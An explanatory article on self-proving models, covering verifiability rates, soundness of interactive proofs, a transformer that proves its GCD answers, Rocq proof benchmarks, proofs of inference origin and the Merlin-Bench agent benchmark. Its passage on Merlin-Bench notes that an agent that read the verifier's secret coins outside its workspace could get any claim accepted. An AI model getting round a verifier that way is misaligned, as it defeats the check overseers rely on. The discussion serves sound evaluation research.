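# Verifiability rates and the reliability of model outputs that a verifier checks

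## What a verifier guarantees and what a verifiability rate measures

A verifiability rate is the share of inputs for which a verifier accepts a machine-learning model's answer and proof. The proof is further data that the model returns with its answer, and the verifier is a separate program that examines both and either accepts or rejects. Accuracy measures how often the answers are right, whether or not anything supports them. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defined the verifiability rate and took its notion of proof from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff founded in 1985.

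*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) starts with a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average cannot settle whether 42 is right. The score could be the same whether the model's failures were scattered at random or included every question of the student's kind. Even if the question is typical of the benchmark, the student knows only that the answer is 90% likely to be right. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since a model can argue fluently for a wrong answer and can also botch the argument for a right one. Paradise separates average-case trust, which a test set can support, from worst-case trust in a particular output, which it cannot.

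### Correctness, completeness and soundness

Fix a distribution μ over inputs and a function F\* that gives the right answer F\*(x) for each input x. Language models sample their outputs, so one input may lead to different answers on different runs, and the correctness rate averages over that randomness too:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim P(x)}\big[\,y = F^*(x)\,\big]$$

Here P is the model, and y ∼ P(x) means that y is an output the model samples on input x.

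An interactive proof is an exchange between a prover and a verifier about a claim, in this case that y is the right answer to x. The prover, which need not be trusted, supplies evidence to the verifier, a fixed algorithm that people do trust. In each of R rounds, the verifier sends a query and the prover sends back an answer, which may depend on everything exchanged so far. After the last round, the verifier accepts or rejects. In the simplest case, there is one round with no real query, and the verifier just reads a written proof from the prover. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, while the prover may compute for as long as it needs. As Amit and colleagues point out, the verifier must also use less computation than an honest prover, because otherwise it could work out the answer alone.

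A verifier V for F\* has to meet two conditions. Completeness requires that some honest prover P\* can get every right answer accepted:

$$\Pr\big[V \text{ accepts } (x, F^*(x)) \text{ after interacting with } P^*\big] = 1 \quad\text{for every } x$$

Soundness requires that a wrong answer rarely passes, whatever produces the argument for it:

$$\Pr\big[V \text{ accepts } (x, y) \text{ after interacting with } P'\big] \le s \quad\text{for every prover } P', \text{ every } x \text{ and every } y \ne F^*(x)$$

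The number s is the soundness error. "Every prover" includes provers with unlimited computing power, provers whose designers have read the verifier's source code, and models trained for months against this verifier. The only restriction is that the prover must not know the verifier's random choices in advance.

A check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s illustrates where s comes from. It tests the claim that an n-by-n matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier draws a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if they are equal. If C is the true product, they always are. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Flipping the j-th entry of r then changes the i-th entry of (AB − C)r, so of any two vectors that differ only in their j-th entry, at most one makes A(Br) equal Cr. Hence s is at most 1/2. The check takes about n²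 operations, fewer than multiplying the matrices would. Running it 20 times with fresh random vectors, and accepting only if every run passes, brings s below one in a million.

Repetition reduces soundness error in interactive proofs in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies it to GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum that lets a verifier check large computations with little work. Running σ copies of the protocol in parallel cuts the soundness error from a constant to 2^−σ and multiplies the communication and both parties' running time by σ.

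In each of these cases s comes out of a mathematical analysis of the verifier, and no test set is involved. Amit and colleagues assume that a person carries out that analysis. A machine can now check it as well. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a machine-checked proof that the soundness error of GKR is at most

$$\frac{w_{\text{out}} + \sum_i 5w_i}{|\mathbb{F}|}$$

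for a computation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications, with 2^{w_i} operations in layer i, over a finite field with |𝔽| elements. With 20 layers of about a million operations each and a field of about 2^61 elements, the bound comes to less than 10^−15.

Definitions vary somewhat. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also allows completeness to fail occasionally. A true claim passes with probability at least 1 − ε_c, a false one fails with probability at least 1 − ε_s, and ε_c + ε_s must be less than one. The soundness defined above is statistical, so its bound holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Under computational soundness, as *How to Avoid Debate* explains, a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can run, so the guarantee covers only provers with bounded resources.

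In principle, very many questions have a verifier of this kind. Paradise recalls the theorem IP = PSPACE, from around 1990, which shows that every claim a computer can decide using a polynomial amount of memory has an efficient interactive verifier. The theorem does not guarantee that the honest prover's computation is practical, and for hard problems it may not be.

### Verifiability

Completeness is about an honest prover that never slips, and no trained model is that prover. The verifiability rate records how close a given model comes:

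$$\beta = \Pr_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim P(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts } (x,y) \text{ after interacting with } P\,\big]$$

The model P produces y and then acts as the prover for y. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts y with probability at least β, taken over the draw of the input, the model's sampling and the verifier's random choices.

Because the function F\* does not appear on the right-hand side, estimating β takes only fresh inputs and a copy of the verifier, whereas estimating α requires an answer key. This makes it possible to evaluate a model on questions that nobody has answered yet. With 1,000 inputs, an estimated acceptance rate of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

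Soundness is a property of the verifier. It holds for each input separately and against every prover, so it still holds if the model or the mix of questions changes, or if a prover deliberately tries to fool the verifier. Verifiability is a property of a model, relative to one verifier and one distribution of inputs. On harder inputs, the same model's β may drop to almost nothing, but an acceptance still carries the same guarantee. The student with the algebra question therefore does not need β to check the answer 42. If 42 is wrong, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − s. Knowing β would only help predict how often the verifier will accept.

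A verifier's good average record does not guarantee a low chance of error on every input. Hammond and Adam-Day study verifiers that are themselves neural networks, such as a weak, trusted model that has to decide whether a stronger model's code does what the task requires. Training the verifier to minimise its expected loss yields one that is probably right about the next piece of code, but some bad code may still get past it every time. Training against the worst case aims at a low chance of error on any code, which is much harder to achieve with a learned verifier. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the same distinction about selective prediction, in which a system answers some questions and abstains on the rest. Such methods can bound the average error rate on new cases that resemble the labelled ones, whereas a soundness bound applies to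 each false claim.

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed programs that check their own work, which means checking single outputs instead of certifying a whole program. Certifying algorithms return evidence with every result. For example, when asked whether a graph can be coloured with two colours, such an algorithm gives either a colouring or an odd cycle, which proves that no such colouring exists. *iSMC* (2026) brings interactive certification to model checking, the automatic analysis of whether a system's design has a required property.

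### From verifiability to correctness

A high verifiability rate implies a high correctness rate, up to the soundness error. To see why, split the acceptances by whether the answer was right:

$$\beta = \Pr[\text{accepted and right}] + \Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}]$$

The probability of "accepted and right" cannot exceed α, the probability of being right at all. As for "accepted and wrong", the model gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − α, and each wrong answer then passes with probability at most s, which makes at most (1 − α)s. So β ≤ α + (1 − α)s, and solving for α gives

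$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\beta - s}{1 - s}$$

Amit and colleagues state the simpler bound α ≥ β − s, which follows because (1 − α)s is at most s. Paradise sets it as an exercise in the form α ≥ 1 − δ − ε, where δ is the soundness error and ε is the share of inputs on which the verifier rejects the model's answer.

The two bounds hardly differ when s is small. For a model with β = 0.90 and a verifier with s = 0.01, the simple bound puts the correctness rate at 0.89 or more, and the tighter one at about 0.899 or more. With a single run of a check like Freivalds', s can be as large as 0.5, in which case the simple bound is only 0.40 and the tighter one is 0.80. With s = 0, both bounds mean that the model is right at least 90% of the time. These bounds apply to all the model's answers, including the rejected ones. When s is above zero, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong depends on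 how often the model errs.

There is no bound in the other direction, since a model could be right on every input (α = 1) and never produce a proof that passes (β = 0). Completeness guarantees only that an acceptable proof of each right answer exists, and finding that proof may be harder than finding the answer. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute greatest common divisors, and it was right on 98.8% of inputs but proved its answer on only 60.3%. When s = 0, the difference α − β is the share of inputs on which the model is right but fails to produce a proof that passes. Freivalds' check has no such gap, because its verifier needs no help from the prover and accepts every right answer.

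A rejection is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, since a right answer can come with a faulty proof. Amit and colleagues advise a user whose output is rejected to run the model again or find a better one. Running it again is free of risk only when s = 0. Otherwise each wrong attempt has another chance of being accepted, and the chance that at least one of k wrong attempts passes can reach 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is nearly 10% when s = 0.01 and k = 10.

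So far each question has had one right answer, and any other answer has counted as wrong. Amit and colleagues relax both assumptions with a loss function that assigns each answer a number between 0 (right) and 1. Their example is counting the primes up to some x below a billion. The loss is the distance from the true count divided by 10⁹, so a user who accepts errors of up to 1,000 sets a threshold λ of 10^−6. The verifier must accept answers with loss 0 when an honest prover supports them, and must reject answers with loss above λ except with probability s. It may accept or reject answers in between. The same bound applies, so at least a share β − s of the model's answers have loss at most λ.

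The same scheme covers questions with several right answers, such as "Find a factor of this number" or any request to write a program, because the loss can be 0 for more than one answer. An input may also have no right answer. A sound verifier then rejects nearly anything the model outputs, so such inputs lower β however good the model is.

### Proof assistants, kernels and specifications

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software that mechanically checks every step of a proof. People or models write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In the terms above, a proof assistant is a verifier with one round and no randomness, and s = 0 if its logic and code are free of error. Zhang and colleagues class proof assistants as exact checkers, in contrast to randomised ones like Freivalds'. Amit and colleagues note that models that write proofs in Lean,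 Rocq or a similar system are self-proving models for that system.

The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a finished proof. Most of the code around it searches for proofs, fills in routine steps or translates convenient notation into the formal language. A bug in the kernel can let an invalid proof through, whereas a bug in the search code cannot do so by itself, because the kernel checks the finished proof from scratch. Designers therefore keep kernels small enough for people to read in full and for others to write a second, independent one as a cross-check. Even then, something has to be trusted without a further check. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses the regress that begins when one asks for a verifier of the verifier, and warns that a program that verifies itself could contain an error that makes it report itself correct.

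A specification is the formal statement of what a program or theorem must satisfy, and the verifier checks a proof only against that statement. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, and a sound kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. For many programming tasks, nobody has a full formal specification. Hammond and Adam-Day assume this in their example, where the task is specified by a mixture of ordinary language and implicit knowledge of the world.

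A formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal problem or requirement meant. No kernel can test this, because the informal version is not part of its input. For example, a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove turns an informal proof into formal subgoals. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proof assistant checks these subgoals exactly, but the formal theorem may not match the original claim. Small conventions can cause a mismatch. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may state something different. When a statement is unfaithful, the verifier is still sound, but for a different F\* from the one the user had in mind.

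### Proof that an answer is right and proof of where it came from

Cryptographers also speak of proofs of model outputs, but in a different sense. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model cannot tell from the returned text which model wrote it, or whether the provider used a cheaper, more heavily compressed version than it advertised. In the system that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, the provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights, and later attaches to each output a proof that the model with those weights produced that text from that prompt. For Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with openly available weights, one graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system with the same purpose.

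The soundness error of Sable's interactive proof, 2^−103, bounds only the chance that a provider passes off text that the committed model did not produce. If the model answers 41 where the right answer is 42, an honest provider's proof still passes. In the notation used above, F\* is now the model's own computation, including its mistakes. The field's vocabulary can obscure this. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) write in *ZKTorch* that such proofs convince the user that the model's "output is correct", meaning that the model computed it faithfully.

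Solberg reports accuracy separately, which is necessary because the system's proofs cover an integer version of the model that differs from the original. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A customer who has a proof of origin and a benchmark score for the integer model knows that the model with that score wrote the answer. For the student with the algebra question, that would rule out a substituted model but would not change the nine-to-one odds.

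## A small transformer that proves its greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested their definition on greatest common divisors. They posted the experiment in May 2024, and it appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025). Euclid's algorithm can do this task without a neural network, but the task makes a good test because its verifier needs only two lines of arithmetic and has soundness error zero, so every answer the verifier accepts is correct. François Charton had already shown that small transformers can learn to compute greatest common divisors. It was an open question whether they could also learn to prove their answers correct.

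### The proof system

By Bézout's theorem, the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers x₀ and x₁ equals z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ for some integers z₀ and z₁, either of which may be negative. These two integers, the Bézout coefficients, serve as the proof. The prover sends them along with its claimed divisor y, and the verifier accepts if and only if both of these hold:

$$y = z_0x_0 + z_1x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \text{ divides both } x_0 \text{ and } x_1$$

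For 210 and 45, the answer 15 comes with the coefficients −1 and 5. The verifier computes −1·210 + 5·45 = 15, checks that 15 divides both numbers (210 = 14·15 and 45 = 3·15), and accepts.

Suppose a model claims 5 instead. This passes the divisibility test, since 5 divides both numbers. But z₀·210 + z₁·45 = 15·(14z₀ + 3z₁) is a multiple of 15 whatever the coefficients are, so it cannot equal 5. A claim of 30 fails the divisibility test because 30 does not divide 45, even though the coefficients −2 and 10 give 450 − 420 = 30.

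The same reasoning covers every input. If g is the true greatest common divisor, then g divides x₀ and x₁ and hence any sum z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, so only multiples of g can pass the first test. Only common divisors can pass the second, and none of those is larger than g, so g is the only positive number that passes both. The verifier must also require a positive answer, because −15 = 210 − 5·45 divides both 210 and 45 and would pass both tests. The paper's appendix leaves this condition implicit, but an implementation should include it.

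The verifier sends the model no queries and uses no randomness. It needs two multiplications, an addition and two remainders. It accepts any coefficients that produce the answer, so 2 and −9 also prove the answer 15, since 420 − 405 = 15.

An honest prover is easy to construct, because an extended version of Euclid's algorithm finds the coefficients along with the divisor. For 210 and 45, it divides repeatedly until nothing is left over, giving 210 = 4·45 + 30, then 45 = 1·30 + 15, then 30 = 2·15. The last nonzero remainder, 15, is the greatest common divisor. Working backwards gives 15 = 45 − 30 = 45 − (210 − 4·45) = 5·45 − 210.

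### The model and its data

The model is a GPT-style transformer with eight layers and 6.3 million parameters, about one five-thousandth as many as Qwen2.5-32B. Amit and colleagues trained it from scratch on a single graphics processor, using only sequences about greatest common divisors.

The input numbers go up to 10,000 and come from a log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude the same weight. So about a quarter of the numbers are below 10, and about 44% of the pairs contain at least one such number. The test set has 1,000 pairs that the model did not see in training.

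The model reads and writes numbers in base 210 because Charton found that transformers do better at this task when the base has many prime factors. Since 210 = 2·3·5·7, the last digit of a number shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it, as the last decimal digit does for 2 and 5. Amit and colleagues trained models in 68 bases to see whether the base also affects proofs. The verifiability rate rose with the number of distinct prime factors of the base, though only by a few percentage points.

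Each training sequence contains the two inputs, then the answer, then the proof. This kind of transformer generates each token from the ones before it, so its answer is already fixed when it starts the proof.

### Three training methods

Transcript learning is imitation. An honest prover answers a large number of inputs, and the researchers record each of its exchanges with the verifier. For greatest common divisors, such a transcript is just the answer and two coefficients. The model then learns to reproduce the transcripts. For each token s that the prover has to supply, a forward pass through the network gives α_s, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded token given everything before it. A backward pass gives the change in the parameters θ that would raise log α_s fastest. The update, with a learning rate λ, is

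$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\cdot\prod_s \alpha_s(\theta)\cdot\sum_s \nabla_\theta\log\alpha_s(\theta)$$

The product is the probability that the model reproduces the whole transcript. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so on average each update follows the gradient of the agreement A(θ), the chance that the model's transcript matches the honest prover's exactly. Because the verifier accepts every honest transcript, the verifiability rate β is at least A(θ), and training raises this lower bound on β. β can exceed A(θ) because valid proofs can differ from the recorded ones. For example, a model that proves the answer 15 with the coefficients 2 and −9 gets no credit if the recorded pair is −1 and 5.

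Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, their notes on a lecture by Paradise, give efficiency as the reason to train a prover when an honest one is already available. An honest prover has to handle every input, including the hardest, while a model only has to handle the inputs that come up and may take less compute to run. This reason does not apply to greatest common divisors, because Euclid's algorithm takes far less compute than any transformer.

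For some harder problems, Amit and colleagues suggest generating the data backwards, starting with the proof. For example, cryptographers sometimes need a prime p together with the factors of p − 1, which are generally hard to find from p. It is much easier to choose the factors, multiply them, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. But a model trained on this data may learn quirks of the construction that do not apply to the inputs people care about.

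Annotated transcript learning adds the first T steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training sequences, between the answer and the coefficients. Each step consists of the current remainder, a running coefficient and the quotient. For 210 and 45, the steps are (210, 1, 4), (45, 0, 1) and (30, 1, 2). At test time the model writes out these steps too, and a trivial program removes them and passes only the final coefficients to the verifier.

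Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, or RLVF, needs no honest prover. The training program draws an input, has the model produce an answer and a proof, and runs the verifier. After a rejection it changes nothing. After an acceptance it makes the tokens that the model has just produced more likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda\cdot\sum_s \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\pi_s \mid x, \pi_{<s})$$

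Here π is the transcript, π_s its s-th token and π_{<s} everything before that token.

This procedure optimises β itself. For a given input, the verifier's code determines which transcripts pass. Training cannot change that set, only how often the model's output falls inside it. So β is a sum of probabilities over a fixed set,

$$\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\sum_{\pi \text{ accepted}} P_\theta(\pi\mid x)$$

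and the same identity about logarithms gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Acc}(x,\pi)\cdot\sum_s \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\pi_s\mid x,\pi_{<s})\Big]$$

where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The expression in brackets is exactly the direction of the RLVF update. The verifier contributes only a 0 or a 1, so nobody has to differentiate it. The product of probabilities from transcript learning drops out, since the model's own sampling already produces likely transcripts more often. And because s = 0 here, a wrong answer never earns an update.

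However, RLVF learns only from proofs the verifier accepts. If a model gets one proof in a million accepted, a batch of 2,048 inputs will almost always produce no accepted proofs. Zhao and Kang explain that people usually do some transcript learning first for this reason. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, uses much the same loop. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of RLVF with an added penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

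For transcript learning they also prove a convergence theorem. It assumes access to honest transcripts and four further conditions:

- The agreement A(θ) is a concave function of the parameters.
- The gradient of every token's log-probability has norm at most B_Lip.
- Some parameter vector θ\* with norm below B_Norm achieves A(θ\*) ≥ 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

Suppose training runs for N steps with a suitable learning rate, one transcript per step, where

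$$N \ge \frac{4\,C^2 B_{\text{Norm}}^2 B_{\text{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Then the average of the parameters along the way has an expected verifiability rate of at least 1 − ε.

The proof treats training as stochastic gradient ascent. Each update direction is a sum of at most C gradients multiplied by a probability, so its norm is at most C·B_Lip. A textbook result then bounds the expected shortfall from A(θ\*) by B_Norm·C·B_Lip/√N, which is at most ε/2 for this N. The number of transcripts this bound requires grows with the square of the message length.

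Concavity does not hold for neural networks in general, and Paradise presents it as an assumption needed to reason about convergence at all. The theorem therefore does not predict how well the actual transformer will do. The condition on θ\* is also stricter than it looks. If the honest prover chose at random between two valid proofs, no model could match it more than half the time, and the theorem would not apply even to a model that proved every answer. Amit and colleagues leave the convergence of RLVF open.

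### Right, proved, and right but unproved

Amit and colleagues report the first two columns below. The other two follow by subtraction, because with s = 0 every proved answer is right.

| Training | Right (α) | Proved (β) | Right but unproved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (baseline) | 99.8% | – | – | 0.2% |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% | 1.1% |
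| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

Per 1,000 pairs, the verifier accepts 960 of the annotated model's answers, and all 960 are right. On another 26 pairs the answer is right but the coefficients are wrong. On the remaining 14 the answer itself is wrong, and the verifier is guaranteed to reject it. About two in three of the 40 rejected answers are therefore right, but someone without an answer key cannot tell which. With plain transcript learning, the verifier would reject 397 answers, 97% of which would be right. The baseline model makes only two mistakes per 1,000 pairs, but its output doesn't show which answers are wrong.

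The three provers differ greatly in how many of their answers they can prove, but hardly at all in how often they are right. The order of the tokens helps explain this. The answer comes before the Euclidean working, so the working can help with the coefficients but not with the answer.

The annotated models must have learned some way of getting to the coefficients without writing out every step of Euclid's algorithm. A model that only carried out the algorithm step by step could prove its answer only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within T steps, the number included in its training sequences. Amit and colleagues estimated the share of such pairs from 100,000 samples for each value of T that they tried. Verifiability rates were higher with more steps, and at every T the trained models' rate exceeded that share.

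The paper gives inconsistent figures for the RLVF run. The final rate is 78.3% in the results table and 79.3% in the text, a difference well within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test. The starting rate varies more. It is 40% in the text and 48% in the graph of the run, while the table suggests a baseline of 60.3%. Depending on which figures are used, RLVF added between 18 and 39 percentage points. There was only one such run, and it took four million iterations over a month and four days. An annotated run took about 75 minutes, but it relied on an algorithm that could already find the proofs.

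It is unclear how far these results carry over to other tasks. Proofs are easy to find for greatest common divisors, so the 96% rate is a poor guide to problems where proofs are hard to find. The rate was also measured on a single distribution, in which small numbers are common, and it might be close to zero on pairs of ten-digit numbers. Each skill also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as a next step.

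### Estimating the rate without an answer key

The "Proved" column needed no answer key, only new inputs and the verifier. Each entry in it is a proportion and comes with the usual sampling error. If the verifier accepts a share p̂ of n independent inputs, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

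where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 960 acceptances in 1,000 the interval is roughly 94.6% to 97.0%. For transcript learning it is 57.2% to 63.3%, and with RLVF added 75.6% to 80.7%, so chance in the choice of test pairs cannot account for the differences between the methods.

Because s = 0, the lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the correctness rate. An evaluator could therefore conclude from the 960 acceptances alone, with 95% confidence, that the model is right at least 94.6% of the time. Establishing the higher figure of 98.6% requires labelled examples.

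The interval narrows slowly as inputs are added. Estimating a rate near 96% to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,500 inputs, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 150,000. Having experts label 150,000 inputs would usually be infeasible, but a verifier needs only computing time to check them. Adding test inputs still doesn't show how the rate would change if someone retrained the model from a different random start, so Amit and colleagues ran each annotated setting three times.

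In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models the same 100 theorems from real projects in Coq, now called Rocq. Each model had one attempt per theorem, with no tools and no chance to repair a failed proof. Gemma 4 proved 12 theorems, Llama 3.3 proved 8, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite proved 1, and Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-OSS proved none. Because of the test conditions, these low rates don't show what frontier agents can prove.

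Zero successes in 100 do not show that a model's rate is zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which here is 3.7%. A model with a true rate of 3% would fail on all 100 theorems about one time in twenty. Some common methods do not show this uncertainty. The textbook standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is zero when p̂ is zero. Ryan and colleagues also calculated a bootstrap interval by repeatedly resampling whole projects, since theorems from the same project tend to be related. For the three models without a success, this interval was 0% to 0%, because resampling cannot produce a success that the data do not contain. They print the interval but warn readers not to take it as evidence of a zero rate.

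Qwen hit the 4,096-token limit on 98 of its 100 attempts, and every GPT-OSS attempt was either cut off or contained a syntax error. The zero rate therefore applies to these models with this prompt and token limit, and is little evidence of whether they could have found the proofs under other conditions.

Ryan and colleagues don't rank the models, even though Gemma proved 12 theorems and Llama proved 8. Since all the models were tested on the same theorems, a proper comparison of two models would count the theorems that one proved and the other didn't, rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. The subgroup results are also too small to show that the models do worse on theorems with long human-written proofs. No model proved any of those 23 theorems, but zero in 23 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%, which is higher than Gemma's rate on the full set.

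Other features of the study would be worth copying even where success is common. Ryan and colleagues fixed the theorem selection, the prompts and the acceptance rules before the main run. They repeated an attempt only when the evaluation system had failed, and then without changing the proof. Every accepted proof had to pass again in a fresh environment, and all 21 did. They also ran three standard automatic tactics on the same theorems, which proved 7 of them. Llama's 8 would be hard to interpret without that baseline.

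### Proving a rate to an outside evaluator

In all these measurements, whoever reports the rate has run the model on every test input. This can be expensive, especially if a person has to judge each output, and the owner of a model usually has far more resources than an outside evaluator. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way for the owner to do most of the work without anyone having to trust the owner. The owner claims that some yes-or-no criterion holds for a share σ of the model's outputs. The criterion might be that the answer is right, that a human judge considers it harmless, or that a verifier accepts the proof. In the last case, σ is a claimed verifiability rate.

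The evaluator should accept with high probability if the true share is within ε_c of the claim, and reject with high probability if it is more than ε_f away. An evaluator working alone would have to evaluate on the order of 1/g² outputs, where g = ε_f − ε_c. In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the owner evaluates about 1/g² outputs and the evaluator only about 1/g.

The simplest way to achieve this is spot-checking. The evaluator draws m inputs and sends them to the owner, who returns a yes or no for each. The evaluator confirms that the share of yeses is close to σ, then independently evaluates a random sample of the inputs. A dishonest owner has to falsify at least half a percent of the answers to move the share by half a percentage point, and random checks soon find a false one.

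If g = 0.02 and each of the two stages, the sampling and the spot checks, is allowed a 5% chance of error, the constants that Couteau and colleagues use give an m of about 74,000. An owner whose claim is off by more than ε_f must then falsify over 0.5% of the entries, and the chance that 600 random checks miss every false entry is below 5%. The owner must send all the entries before learning which the evaluator will check. The more elaborate protocols in the paper need about the same number of evaluations but less communication.

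These savings apply to evaluating outputs and do not always extend to collecting inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that if the inputs come from real use, the evaluator still has to draw on the order of 1/g² fresh ones, however long the exchange with the owner, unless the share is close to 0 or 1. If a program generates synthetic inputs from random seeds, about 1/g are enough. A lottery result announced after the owner has fixed the model can also determine a public test set, which the owner evaluates once and any number of evaluators can then spot-check. However, the certificate covers only the synthetic distribution. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between synthetic and real inputs, the share on real inputs may differ from the certified one by up to τ, and the protocol does not measure τ.

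The owner and the evaluator may also judge the same output differently. Couteau and colleagues show that their method still works if the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sides disagree on 2% of yes-or-no judgements, g has to exceed four percentage points.

Couteau and colleagues describe self-proving models as complementary to their own approach, and neither can replace the other. A certified average does not make any single answer less doubtful. Valid Bézout coefficients for 960 answers prove that those answers are right, but not that the model found them, since the owner could have run Euclid's algorithm and submitted its output. To learn the model's own β, an evaluator has to see the model produce at least the proofs selected for spot-checking.

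## Frontier agents that must prove claims under a fixed protocol

Amit and colleagues' transformer learned to prove one kind of claim to one verifier, in a single message. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose agents, meaning language models that can write and run code, on 15 kinds of claim. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, takes its name from complexity theory, where the prover is traditionally called Merlin and the verifier Arthur. An agent receives a problem, a description of the protocol and a connection to the verifier, then has ten minutes to get the verifier to accept its claim. Some protocols take hundreds of rounds.

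### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can send the renaming. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because nobody knows a form of short, easily checked certificate that exists for every such pair. A classic interactive proof lets the prover convince a verifier without such a certificate.

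Take two graphs with ten vertices each. G₀ is a prism: two pentagons, with an edge between each vertex of one and the matching vertex of the other. G₁ is a Möbius ladder: a ring of ten vertices, with an edge between each vertex and the one opposite. Both have 15 edges, and every vertex in both has three neighbours. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and one round goes like this:

1. The verifier flips a coin to choose G₀ or G₁ and keeps the result secret.
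2. It renames the vertices of the chosen graph at random and sends the renamed graph, H, to the prover.
3. The prover replies 0 or 1, according to which graph it thinks H came from.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the reply matches the coin.

For this pair, the prover can try to colour the vertices of H with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. This works on the Möbius ladder because colours can alternate around the ring, and opposite vertices are five steps apart, so they also get different colours. It fails on the prism, which contains a pentagon, because two colours can't alternate around five vertices. Renaming the vertices doesn't affect whether such a colouring exists, so the prover is right every time.

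Suppose the claim is false and some renaming σ turns G₀ into G₁. If a renaming π turns G₁ into H, then σ followed by π turns G₀ into H. This matches the renamings that turn G₁ into H one-to-one with those that turn G₀ into H. A random renaming is therefore equally likely to produce H from either graph, so H contains no information about the coin. Any prover, however powerful, guesses the coin correctly with probability exactly 1/2.

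A soundness error of 1/2 (the bound on any prover's chance of getting a false claim accepted) is too large to be useful. As with Freivalds' check, each further round halves the error, so the 24 rounds in Merlin-Bench reduce it to 2^−24, or about one in 17 million. The verifier sends all 24 graphs together and accepts only if all 24 replies are right. Sending the graphs together doesn't help a cheater, because even the full list contains no information about the coins.

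Repetition also increases the chance that an honest but fallible prover fails. If the prover's test were right on 97% of graphs, with independent errors, the prover would get all 24 right only 48% of the time.

The proof also assumes that the coins stay secret. A prover that could read them would pass on any pair of graphs, including two copies of the same one. In Merlin-Bench the verifier runs as a local service the agent talks to, so secrecy depends on access control. The rules forbid the agent from reading anything outside its workspace.

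The benchmark has seven graph pairs of this kind. A short program can tell apart the simplest pair, the prism and the ladder, which have 1,402 to 2,002 vertices. In the four hardest, with 3,600 to 10,800 vertices, the two graphs are built from the same small gadgets and differ only in whether the number of twisted connections between gadgets is odd or even. The agent has to work out how to recover that parity from a scrambled list of edges.

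### Rounds that build on each other

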